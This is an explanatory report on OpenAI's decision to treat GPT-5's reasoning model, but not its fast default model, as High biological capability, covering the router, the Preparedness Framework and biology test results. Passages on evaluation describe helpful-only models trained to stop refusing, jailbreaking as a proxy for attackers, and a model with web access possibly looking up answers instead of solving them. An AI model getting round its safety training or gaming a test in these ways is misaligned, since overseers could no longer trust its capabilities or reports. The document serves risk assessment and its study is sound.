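# OpenAI's High biology designation for GPT-5's reasoning models but not its fast default model

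## The GPT-5 models, the router and OpenAI's High threshold

GPT-5 is a family of language models that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Under its own safety policy, OpenAI treated the family's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and turned on extra safeguards. It did not give that designation to gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT. Software that OpenAI calls the router normally selected between the two models for ChatGPT users, which raises the question of whether it makes sense to apply a risk designation to a single model within such a product.

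OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, does not state that the company tested gpt-5-main, the fast model, against the High threshold and found it below. The most anyone can claim is that OpenAI did not designate the model High.

### The models

The card names six versions of GPT-5 and matches each to the older model it succeeded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes what ChatGPT users would get, and its *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) describes what developers would get. Developers use the API, which lets their own software send requests to OpenAI's models, and pay by use. The pro version was missing from the API at launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 not AGI but capable of generating software on demand*.

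| Name in the system card | Predecessor | Reasoning model? | In ChatGPT | In the API at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | No | Default for most questions | Yes, as gpt-5-chat-latest |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | No | Fallback after a usage limit | Not listed |
| gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI o3 | Yes | Through the router, or by hand on paid plans | Yes, as gpt-5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | OpenAI o4-mini | Yes | Fallback after a usage limit | Yes, as gpt-5-mini |
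| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | Not listed | Yes, as gpt-5-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | OpenAI o3 Pro | Yes | Pro and Team plans | No |

The last row is the same gpt-5-thinking model run with what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute, which means that it does more computation in parallel on a question before answering.

The name "GPT-5" meant different things in ChatGPT and the API. In ChatGPT it meant the whole system of fast models, reasoning models and router. In the API it meant only the reasoning model, and developers had to request any other model by name. In the system card, OpenAI mentioned only the reasoning model and its mini and nano versions as available in the API, but its post for developers added that ChatGPT's non-reasoning model was available as gpt-5-chat-latest. That model cost the same as the full reasoning model, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10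 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It could handle 128,000 tokens at a time, according to OpenAI's product page for the model, *GPT-5 Chat*, compared with 400,000 for the reasoning models. From the first day, developers could therefore use the fast model, which OpenAI had not designated High, without going through the router.

Later in 2025 OpenAI renamed the fast model GPT-5 Instant and kept the name GPT-5 Thinking for the reasoning model. It also used the Instant and Thinking labels for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and later versions.

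### Fast models and reasoning models

A fast model such as gpt-5-main begins its reply straight away, while a reasoning model first writes a long internal chain of thought, which takes more time and computing power. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI wrote that the models learn during training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

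In the API, developers can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much scratch work the model does, to minimal, low, medium or high. The default is medium. OpenAI found that going above low added little on simple retrieval from long documents but several percentage points on a test of reasoning about charts. At minimal effort, gpt-5 answers quickly, as the fast model does, but it is still the designated reasoning model with most of its thinking removed.

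In the system card, how the reasoning models compared with the fast ones depended on the test. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations graded against criteria that physicians defined, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. The gap was much narrower on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly, gpt-5-main 46%, and the small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, only 22%, although the small model's 40.3% on HealthBench Hard was well above gpt-5-main's score.

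A plausible reading is that the fast model, gpt-5-main, has nearly as much factual knowledge as the large reasoning model but falls behind when a question needs several steps of working. Neither test is about weapons, so the results don't show whether a model reaches the High threshold.

### How the router works

In ChatGPT the router stands between the user's message and the models. It draws on four kinds of signal, which OpenAI listed without explaining how the router weighs them:

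- the type of conversation
- the complexity of the request
- whether the request needs tools
- the user's explicit intent, for example the words "think hard about this" in the prompt

On that basis the router sends the message to either the fast model or the reasoning model, and the answer appears in the same conversation either way. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call this "a single auto-switching system". None of the signals OpenAI described measures danger. A hard question about growing viruses would go to the reasoning model because it is hard, or because the user asked for more thought.

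OpenAI said that it would continuously train the router after launch on real use, based on when users switched models themselves, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. If users kept switching to the reasoning model for some kind of question, the router would presumably learn to send such questions there automatically. The set of questions that reached the designated model could therefore change from month to month without a new model or system card.

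Usage limits also affected which model answered. Once a user reached the limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining queries. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* reported the limits from OpenAI's support document. Free users had 10 messages every five hours before the chat moved to GPT-5 mini, plus one message a day with GPT-5 Thinking. Subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the individual paid plans, had 80 messages every three hours and could manually select GPT-5 Thinking for 200 messages a week. Pro and Team users had no fixed limit. Four different models could therefore answer the same question in ChatGPT, depending on how the router classified it and how many messages the user had already sent.

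The weekly limit on Thinking applied only when users selected the reasoning model by hand, not when the router switched to it automatically, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the Plus limits to 160 ordinary messages every three hours and 3,000 Thinking messages a week.

Users could also overrule the router. At launch, paid subscribers had a menu with two main entries, GPT-5 (the routed system) and GPT-5 Thinking, and typing a request to think hard had the same effect as choosing the second. Later in August, Altman replaced this menu with a choice of "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking", as Novyny.LIVE's *ChatGPT 5 gets major upgrade with 3 new response modes* reported, with the mini reasoning model as the fallback after the weekly limit. Paid subscribers could now also select the fast model directly,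 though Altman expected most people to stay on Auto.

In an update dated 11 December 2025, OpenAI switched off automatic routing to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Those users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT but kept them available in the API.

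At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI also said that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning capabilities into a single model "in the near future". However, its 2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still describes separate Instant and Thinking models and a control for turning automatic switching between them on or off. The problem of designating one model among several therefore continued after GPT-5.

### High and Critical

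The term High comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and requiring safeguards against them. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, applied to the GPT-5 launch. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research).

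Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches Critical when they present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, OpenAI says it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

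An earlier version of the policy also had levels called low and medium. OpenAI dropped them in version 2, saying they played no part in how the work ran in practice. A model that falls short of High now has no level, which may be part of the reason gpt-5-main has no published rating.

In biology and chemistry, a model meets the High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done without the model, given unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021. A new model can therefore meet the threshold without being more helpful than last year's chatbot, which is not part of the baseline. When OpenAI restated the threshold in its 2025 system cards, it shortened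 the definition to meaningful help for a novice in creating severe biological harm, without mentioning the baseline year.

The Critical threshold is much higher than High. A model would reach Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the most dangerous class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recognises. It would also qualify if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI has not claimed that GPT-5 can do either.

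Although the category also covers chemistry, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because it judges biological threats to be potentially more severe. When the company first used the High label, Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, gave a reason for focusing on novices. He argued that materials for a nuclear weapon are hard to get, but that materials are less of a barrier for biological threats, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, which a model that gives expert advice reduces.

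### Who decides

The decision goes through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of safety leaders from across OpenAI. Staff first run automated tests on a covered model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

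The SAG can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. Test scores alone do not settle the conclusion, because the policy calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. For a model at High, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report and judges whether the planned protections sufficiently minimise the risk.

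This process produces a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the SAG's participation. This leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse a decision. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but the designation is the company's judgement about its own product, and no outsider has to agree before a model gets the High label or goes without it.

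The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI gives "every frontier model" it plans to release as an example. The SAG also decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear.

### ChatGPT agent, the first High release

OpenAI had used the High label once before GPT-5, for ChatGPT agent, which it released three weeks earlier, on 17 July 2025. The agent was a model from the same family as o3 that could do multi-step research, operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and draw on a user's connected files. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it was treating the launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that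 its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, confirmed that this was the first OpenAI product to receive the classification. She also quoted Barak, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections, even though the company could not be sure that it had reached the High threshold.

Outside observers read the evidence differently. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed to tests on which ChatGPT Agent looked riskier than its predecessors. On "World-Class Biology", a very small benchmark of ten questions, it got four right, against 1.5 for o3. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged the overall results similar to those of o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. The two readings are compatible if the agent was ahead on a few measures and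 level on the rest, and either way the scores alone did not force OpenAI's decision.

The LessWrong post points out that until that July, OpenAI had argued that its models were safe to release because they lacked dangerous capabilities. As late as April 2025, it wrote in the framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI began to rely on safeguards to argue that its models were safe, so it matters a great deal which models those safeguards cover.

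OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent as one model in one product, so it made little difference whether the High label applied to the model or to the launch. When the company took the same precautionary step for GPT-5 in August, it was releasing several models at once, with a router directing requests among them.

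## What OpenAI designated: a model, a launch or a system

The GPT-5 system card describes OpenAI's decision in three ways. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, as High capability in biology and chemistry. In the section on capability tests, it wrote that it decided to treat "this launch" as High. In the section on safeguards, it wrote that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended treating "the release of gpt-5-thinking" as High. The difference matters because the launch also included the fast model, gpt-5-main.

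### What each wording would cover

If OpenAI designated the model, the designation would apply to gpt-5-thinking wherever people use it, in ChatGPT or through the API, and at any level of reasoning effort. It would also outlast the launch, so the model would have kept its status when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API. The fast model, gpt-5-main, would have no designation, and on a strict reading neither would the mini and nano versions of the reasoning model.

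If OpenAI literally designated the launch, the designation would cover everything it released on 7 August 2025, including both fast models and the router. OpenAI would have been treating gpt-5-main as High from its first day, and would have needed safeguards for its answers too. Little else in the card supports this reading. In the sentence after "this launch", OpenAI went back to "this model", and in the next paragraph it discussed only gpt-5-thinking and its pro version. OpenAI had also used "this launch" for ChatGPT agent, and may have carried the phrase over. It called GPT-5 "a unified system" in the card's opening line, but it never designated the system under that name.

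The phrase "the release of gpt-5-thinking" leaves out the fast models, and designating a release is slightly different from designating a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the High level requires OpenAI to have security controls while it develops a model and safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model externally. Designating the model would trigger both requirements, whereas designating the release strictly concerns outsiders' access. The difference had little effect in August 2025, since OpenAI also described security controls for GPT-5, including extra ones against theft of the helpful-only version, which it had trained without refusals.

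The most consistent interpretation is that OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking and used "launch" and "release" loosely to mean making it available. OpenAI also wrote that this was the first time it had released "a model in the API" that it was treating as High, which again applies the label to the model. Still, someone who turned straight to the card's section on capability tests, which contains OpenAI's formal assessment, could reasonably conclude that the company had treated all of GPT-5 as High.

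### Treated as High and found to be High

OpenAI can make three quite different claims about a model and the High threshold:

- The model is High, because OpenAI has concluded that it meets the threshold.
- OpenAI treats the model as High, and applies the safeguards without having reached that conclusion.
- The model is below High, because OpenAI has concluded that it does not meet the threshold.

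OpenAI claimed only that it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High. It later used firmer wording about Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. The GPT-5 card contains no statement that OpenAI believes gpt-5-thinking meets the High threshold in biology, and its wording is closer to "cannot rule out".

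OpenAI said it treated gpt-5-thinking as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future, possibly more capable updates to the model. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but it judged that the model "remains on the cusp" of that ability.

These reasons imply different things about the model. Without definitive evidence, the model might already be over the threshold even though OpenAI couldn't show it. "On the cusp" suggests that OpenAI thought the model was just short. Readiness for future updates would justify the safeguards even if OpenAI had been certain that the current model fell short, because monitoring and enforcement would be working before a stronger version arrived. OpenAI mentioned only precaution in the card's introduction, which makes the decision look like protection against a danger the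 current model might pose, but the word "primarily" in the later section makes it look more like preparation for the next model.

OpenAI did not find that GPT-5 could help a novice make a biological weapon. The designation still had a practical effect, because OpenAI activated the safeguards that its framework attaches to a High model.

Precaution and readiness may also be reasons to designate the fast model as High. Fast models also improve from one version to the next, and OpenAI could have prepared for a more capable gpt-5-main in the same way. It did not say how close gpt-5-main was to the threshold, and it mentioned future updates only to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI first treated a fast model as High in May 2026.

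The SAG's listed options in the framework do not include treating a model as High without deciding whether it is, although OpenAI wrote that the next steps "can include" those options, which leaves room for others. The closest support is a separate commitment to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI went further with gpt-5-thinking by having the safeguards running at launch. The precautionary designation appears to be a practice that OpenAI adopted in addition to its written policy, first for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5.

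### Where OpenAI did declare models below High

OpenAI published no finding below High in biology for any version of GPT-5, but it did for the two other risks that the framework tracks. On cybersecurity, it wrote that the whole family of models, "the gpt-5 model series", does not meet the threshold for High. Its finding on AI self-improvement covers only gpt-5-thinking, which it wrote made modest gains but did not meet the High thresholds.

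In its account of the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI discussed results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. If these reasoning models fall below the High threshold, the fast models presumably do too, which may be why OpenAI could make a blanket statement about the series in cybersecurity but not in biology. In biology, OpenAI had declined to say that gpt-5-thinking was below the threshold, so it would have needed evidence about gpt-5-main itself to say that gpt-5-main was below it.

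Even within one family, it can be hard to tell which model is the strongest, because a smaller model is not always less capable. OpenAI tested the reasoning models in simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the easier ones twice in 30 attempts, and with hints it became the first model to solve a harder scenario built around an online shop. OpenAI thought mini probably did better because the larger model's runs were typically shorter. It judged that mini's results still did not indicate significant cyber risk.

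### The status of each version

The table lists what OpenAI published in the card about each version of GPT-5 and biological risk. The last column refers to the section on safeguards for High biological and chemical risk.

| Version | Reasoning model? | Designation in biology and chemistry | Named in the biology safeguards section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | Treated as High | Yes |
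| gpt-5-thinking-pro | Yes | Treated as High, as the same model | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | None stated separately | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Yes | None stated | No |
| gpt-5-main | No | None stated | No |
| gpt-5-main-mini | No | None stated | No |

The designation also clearly covers the pro version, because OpenAI said it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High whether or not it ran with parallel computation. OpenAI had not rerun ordinary safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, on pro, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy. It did test pro separately in biology, explaining that parallel computation can raise scores on some tests and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold, so a small gain might matter.

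OpenAI never wrote that it was treating gpt-5-thinking-mini as High, but in practice it handled mini as it would a High model. In the safeguards section, it named mini alongside the large model when describing safety training, monitoring of conversations, enforcement against accounts, conditions on API use and a planned programme of wider access for trusted researchers. One could argue that "gpt-5-thinking" in the introduction was meant to include the smaller version, or that "this launch" covered it. OpenAI may also have chosen to protect mini without designating it, which the framework allows.

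It is less clear whether the designation covers the nano version, which is also a reasoning model but which OpenAI did not name in the biology safeguards section. In an appendix, OpenAI published nano's results on standard safety tests, such as whether it produces disallowed content, but those tests do not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI may have left nano out because of its limited ability. Nano answered only 11% of the SimpleQA factual questions correctly, the lowest score among the four GPT-5 models for which OpenAI gave a result. However, OpenAI gave no reason for the omission, and the omission does not prove that nano ran without biological safeguards.

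OpenAI published neither a High designation for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini nor a finding that they were below the threshold. Both models had some protection from safe-completions, OpenAI's name for a method it used to train all the GPT-5 models. This method trains a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, such as a general explanation without laboratory detail, where an older model would either comply fully or refuse. Because OpenAI used it for the whole family, its use does not indicate whether a particular model is near the High threshold.

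The division follows reasoning ability more closely than speed. The designation applies to gpt-5-thinking even at minimal effort, when it replies quickly. Every version that OpenAI named in the biology safeguards section is a reasoning model, and neither fast model appears there. The exception is nano, a reasoning model that OpenAI described as "even smaller and faster" than mini but did not name in that section.

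### What the Preparedness Framework covers

When OpenAI released version 2 of the framework, it promised clearer operational guidance on how it would evaluate, govern and disclose, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). One might hope to find a definition there of what a designation applies to. To illustrate the general rule, that the policy covers deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, OpenAI gave four kinds of example:

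- Every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3.
- Any agentic system, meaning one that can act on its own over several steps, if it substantially advances the frontier of capability. This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use.
- An existing model whose deployment conditions change so much that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI might let customers fine-tune the model, release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or add significant features.
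- Incremental updates and distilled models whose capability rises unexpectedly. A distilled model is one that developers train to imitate another, usually larger, model.

The rule on frontier models clearly covers gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3. It is less certain that the rule covers gpt-5-main, because OpenAI did not define "frontier model" and both of its examples are reasoning models. As the fast model that replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, gpt-5-main is a major product, but not necessarily one at the frontier of capability. If OpenAI saw no plausible chance that gpt-5-main would reach High, the framework did not require it to put the model through the full process.

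Under the rule on changed conditions, a model that OpenAI has already assessed can need a new assessment once customers can fine-tune it or give it new tools, even if OpenAI has not changed its weights. The assessment therefore covers the model together with the conditions of its use. By that logic, a fast model without a designation could later come under the framework without retraining if OpenAI connected it to sufficiently powerful tools.

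The rule on updates and distilled models is difficult to apply, because nobody can learn that a model's capability has risen unexpectedly without testing the model or at least noticing something odd about it. OpenAI added in a footnote that a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it had found below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI does not say in the card how it made mini and nano. If it distilled them from gpt-5-thinking, the exemption would not apply, because OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as High without having determined whether it is above or below the threshold.

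### Whether the framework settles the unit

When a single model has several settings, the strongest one largely decides the status of the whole model. OpenAI tests for the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, using its highest-capability settings and the best available supporting software. It also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. Judging a model by its strongest setting fits the way OpenAI grouped gpt-5-thinking with its pro version, and it explains why the designation would still apply to gpt-5-thinking at minimal effort.

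The framework is much less clear for a launch with several models, because OpenAI uses "model", "deployment" and "covered system" without defining them. The High threshold for biology concerns what "the model" can provide to a novice, and every "covered model" must go through the automated tests. The rules on scope and the choice of safeguards concern a "deployment", and the SAG assesses capability levels "for each deployment in scope". "Covered systems" must have safeguards in place. The most likely reading is that OpenAI measures capability in a model and then designs safeguards for the deployment in which people will use it. That leaves open whether GPT-5, with six versions and a router, was one deployment or several.

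If GPT-5 was one deployment, OpenAI could test its most capable part and apply the result to the whole, without separate results for gpt-5-main. But it would then need to protect the whole deployment or explain why the fast model added no significant risk. If each version was its own deployment, it would make sense to put safeguards on gpt-5-thinking alone, but gpt-5-main would need either its own test results and a conclusion from the SAG, or a judgement that it was outside the framework's scope.

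The GPT-5 card fits neither case completely. OpenAI directed its biological safeguards at particular models, as if each were separate, but gave no biology conclusion for gpt-5-main, as if the assessment of gpt-5-thinking were enough. It may have recorded such a conclusion privately. In the framework, OpenAI commits to documenting its reports to the SAG and the group's reasoning, and lets employees request a summary. It also promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasoning behind its decision "for major deployments", but this doesn't require it to do so for every model in a launch.

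*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment of version 2, describes the new framework's structure as more sensible than the old one's but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the parts on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance OpenAI must have. The undefined unit of designation adds to this problem, because even a strict standard for safeguards would leave OpenAI considerable freedom if it could decide, launch by launch, which models the standard applied to.

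### Whether OpenAI has revised the framework

OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary, so the first review of version 2 was due by April 2026. In May 2026 it issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The new document did not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

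On 18 August 2026, after the preliminary evidence about Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It gave no date or new text. Two weeks later, when it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. At the end of September, it wrote that it was "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI aims to require such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

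OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page listed nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, including an updated Model Spec (the company's document on how its models should behave), but no new version of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, described new safety reviews for research, internal use and external release, but the opening part of the post did not announce a new version either. Until OpenAI publishes one, version 2 still governs what a designation means.

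OpenAI has begun to base some of its controls on how capable a model is or what it is doing, rather than on its name. Under the rules it described in August, OpenAI requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models "of Sol capability or higher", Sol being one of its earlier 2026 models. It applies its strictest security to work involving Astra or its specialised cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work. A rule based on capability would cover a fast model once it became capable enough, whatever OpenAI called it. But these rules govern research inside the company, and OpenAI has not extended them to decide which models in a ChatGPT launch count as High in biology.

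## The biology test results behind the designation

When OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High, it published results from five biology tests of its own and from tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. On these tests, gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3, an older reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 without the designation. The text of the GPT-5 system card includes no biology result for the fast model, gpt-5-main.

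### Getting the most out of a model

OpenAI tests a helpful-only version of a model to measure what a determined attacker could get from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI made one. They used an extra stage of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts, until it refused almost none of them. With mild tuning, the model can keep its scores on general science questions. They treated a helpful-only version of o3 as a proxy for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version (using prompts that defeat its safety training) or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

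How much refusals affect the score depends on the test. The researchers studied gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download two days before it released GPT-5. On long written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the researchers' estimate for an expert. The released version did not refuse often on the other tests, most of which consist of questions that are harmless in themselves.

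OpenAI also ran the tests at the highest verbosity (length of answer) it had trained into the model, above the "high" setting available to developers. It tested gpt-5-thinking-pro too, but the text contains no separate figures for that model. In 2026 OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro to beat another of its models, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in some areas of biology because Pro used roughly ten times as much computation to answer. But extra computation does not always help. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of a model answer the same question and took the most common answer, scores on one of the biology tests did not rise.

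Even with these measures, the results are only a lower bound, because better prompts, more fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out abilities that the testers missed. A high score therefore shows that a model can solve problems of that kind, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

Errors can also make a score too high. For example, a model with web access may find the answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the precautions for two of its biology tests of gpt-oss: a list of blocked sites, an automated check for cheating, and a manual review of every run the check flagged.

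### The five tests

The table gives the human baselines and the results that OpenAI stated in the text of the GPT-5 card, except for the baseline for the long-form questions, which comes from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Long written answers | About 20% for experts | Helpful-only gpt-5-thinking seemed able to handle all five stages of making a threat |
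| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | 350 questions, several correct options | Median expert 22.1% | All models above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | All models above 63%, none above 80%; o3 highest |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions, short answers | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% | All models below both baselines; ChatGPT agent highest |
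| TroubleshootingBench | 52 protocols with three questions each, short answers | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | gpt-5-thinking highest, one percentage point above o3 |

The long-form questions most closely match what the High threshold covers. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and answering them requires accurate, sensitive information about each stage. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, grades the answers against detailed guides, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's.

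OpenAI's result on this test does not set gpt-5-thinking apart from other models, though it sounds alarming. Two days earlier, in the gpt-oss card, OpenAI had used almost the same sentence about every model it compared, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download. Either many models had this ability by August 2025, or the test had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

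The virology test uses questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety about experiments that have gone wrong, and some of the questions include images. Experts scored 22.1%, which looks low partly because OpenAI had switched to a version in which more than one option can be correct. In the gpt-oss card, the human baseline for a virology test of the same size was 40%, presumably because OpenAI was still using the older version with one correct option. The percentages in the two cards are therefore not comparable, but every model beat the human baseline in both.

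Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and seldom write down. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote these questions to be obscure to anyone who had not tried the protocol or did not know the right people in the field. They never published the set, so a model could not have memorised it. The 80% consensus figure uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which is why it is well above the 63% that a strong individual expert achieved.

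The models did worse when they had to diagnose a laboratory problem without a list of options. OpenAI's ProtocolQA test uses published laboratory procedures from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question introduces a serious error into a procedure, describes what happened in the laboratory, and asks how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. No model reached their median score of 42%, including the best performer, ChatGPT agent, which had web access. All the models therefore also fell short of a higher expert score of 54%, which OpenAI calls a consensus and Wallace and colleagues describe as the 80th percentile of experts.

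TroubleshootingBench is a harder version of the same idea. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then invented realistic mistakes, such as mixing a sample incorrectly. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, to indicate the level that would cause concern.

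OpenAI did not state in the text whether gpt-5-thinking passed the 36.4% threshold. In the gpt-oss card two days earlier, it reported that o3 scored highest among the models compared there and that all of them were below the threshold. If o3's score had not changed since then, gpt-5-thinking, which scored one point higher than o3, was just below or just above the threshold.

A one-point lead is also very small, since each question is worth almost two points. According to Wallace and colleagues, experts and models answered 52 questions, one from each protocol. OpenAI published 95% confidence intervals with its results, but warned that they can be too narrow for very small problem sets. The intervals reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but leave out most of the uncertainty about which problems were in the set.

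The models beat most experts when they could choose from a list, but fell short or nearly fell short when they had to find the fault themselves. Finding the fault is probably the more important skill for the High threshold, because a novice whose experiment has failed has no list of options and needs someone to work out what went wrong. The ProtocolQA results are therefore good support for OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence.

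None of the five tests measures the High threshold directly. They compare a model with experts on written tasks, whereas the threshold concerns how much more the model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did. To measure that, OpenAI would need to give novices a laboratory task and let only some of them use the model.

### SecureBio's comparison with o3

SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on the same benchmarks, ten times each. The table gives the average score and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across the ten runs.

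| Benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 ± 1.7% | 42.0 ± 0.9% | 37.7 ± 1.9% | Not given | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0 ± 1.8% | 44.8 ± 3.3% | 40.6 ± 2.5% | 40.4 ± 2.9% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 ± 3.2% | 58.3 ± 2.1% | 42.9 ± 2.6% | 46.0 ± 2.2% | 30.8% |
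| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 ± 1.3% | 49.2 ± 2.1% | 48.2 ± 1.9% | 41.1 ± 1.3% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6 ± 2.9% | 44.1 ± 3.3% | 46.6 ± 2.6% | 47.3 ± 3.1% | Not given |

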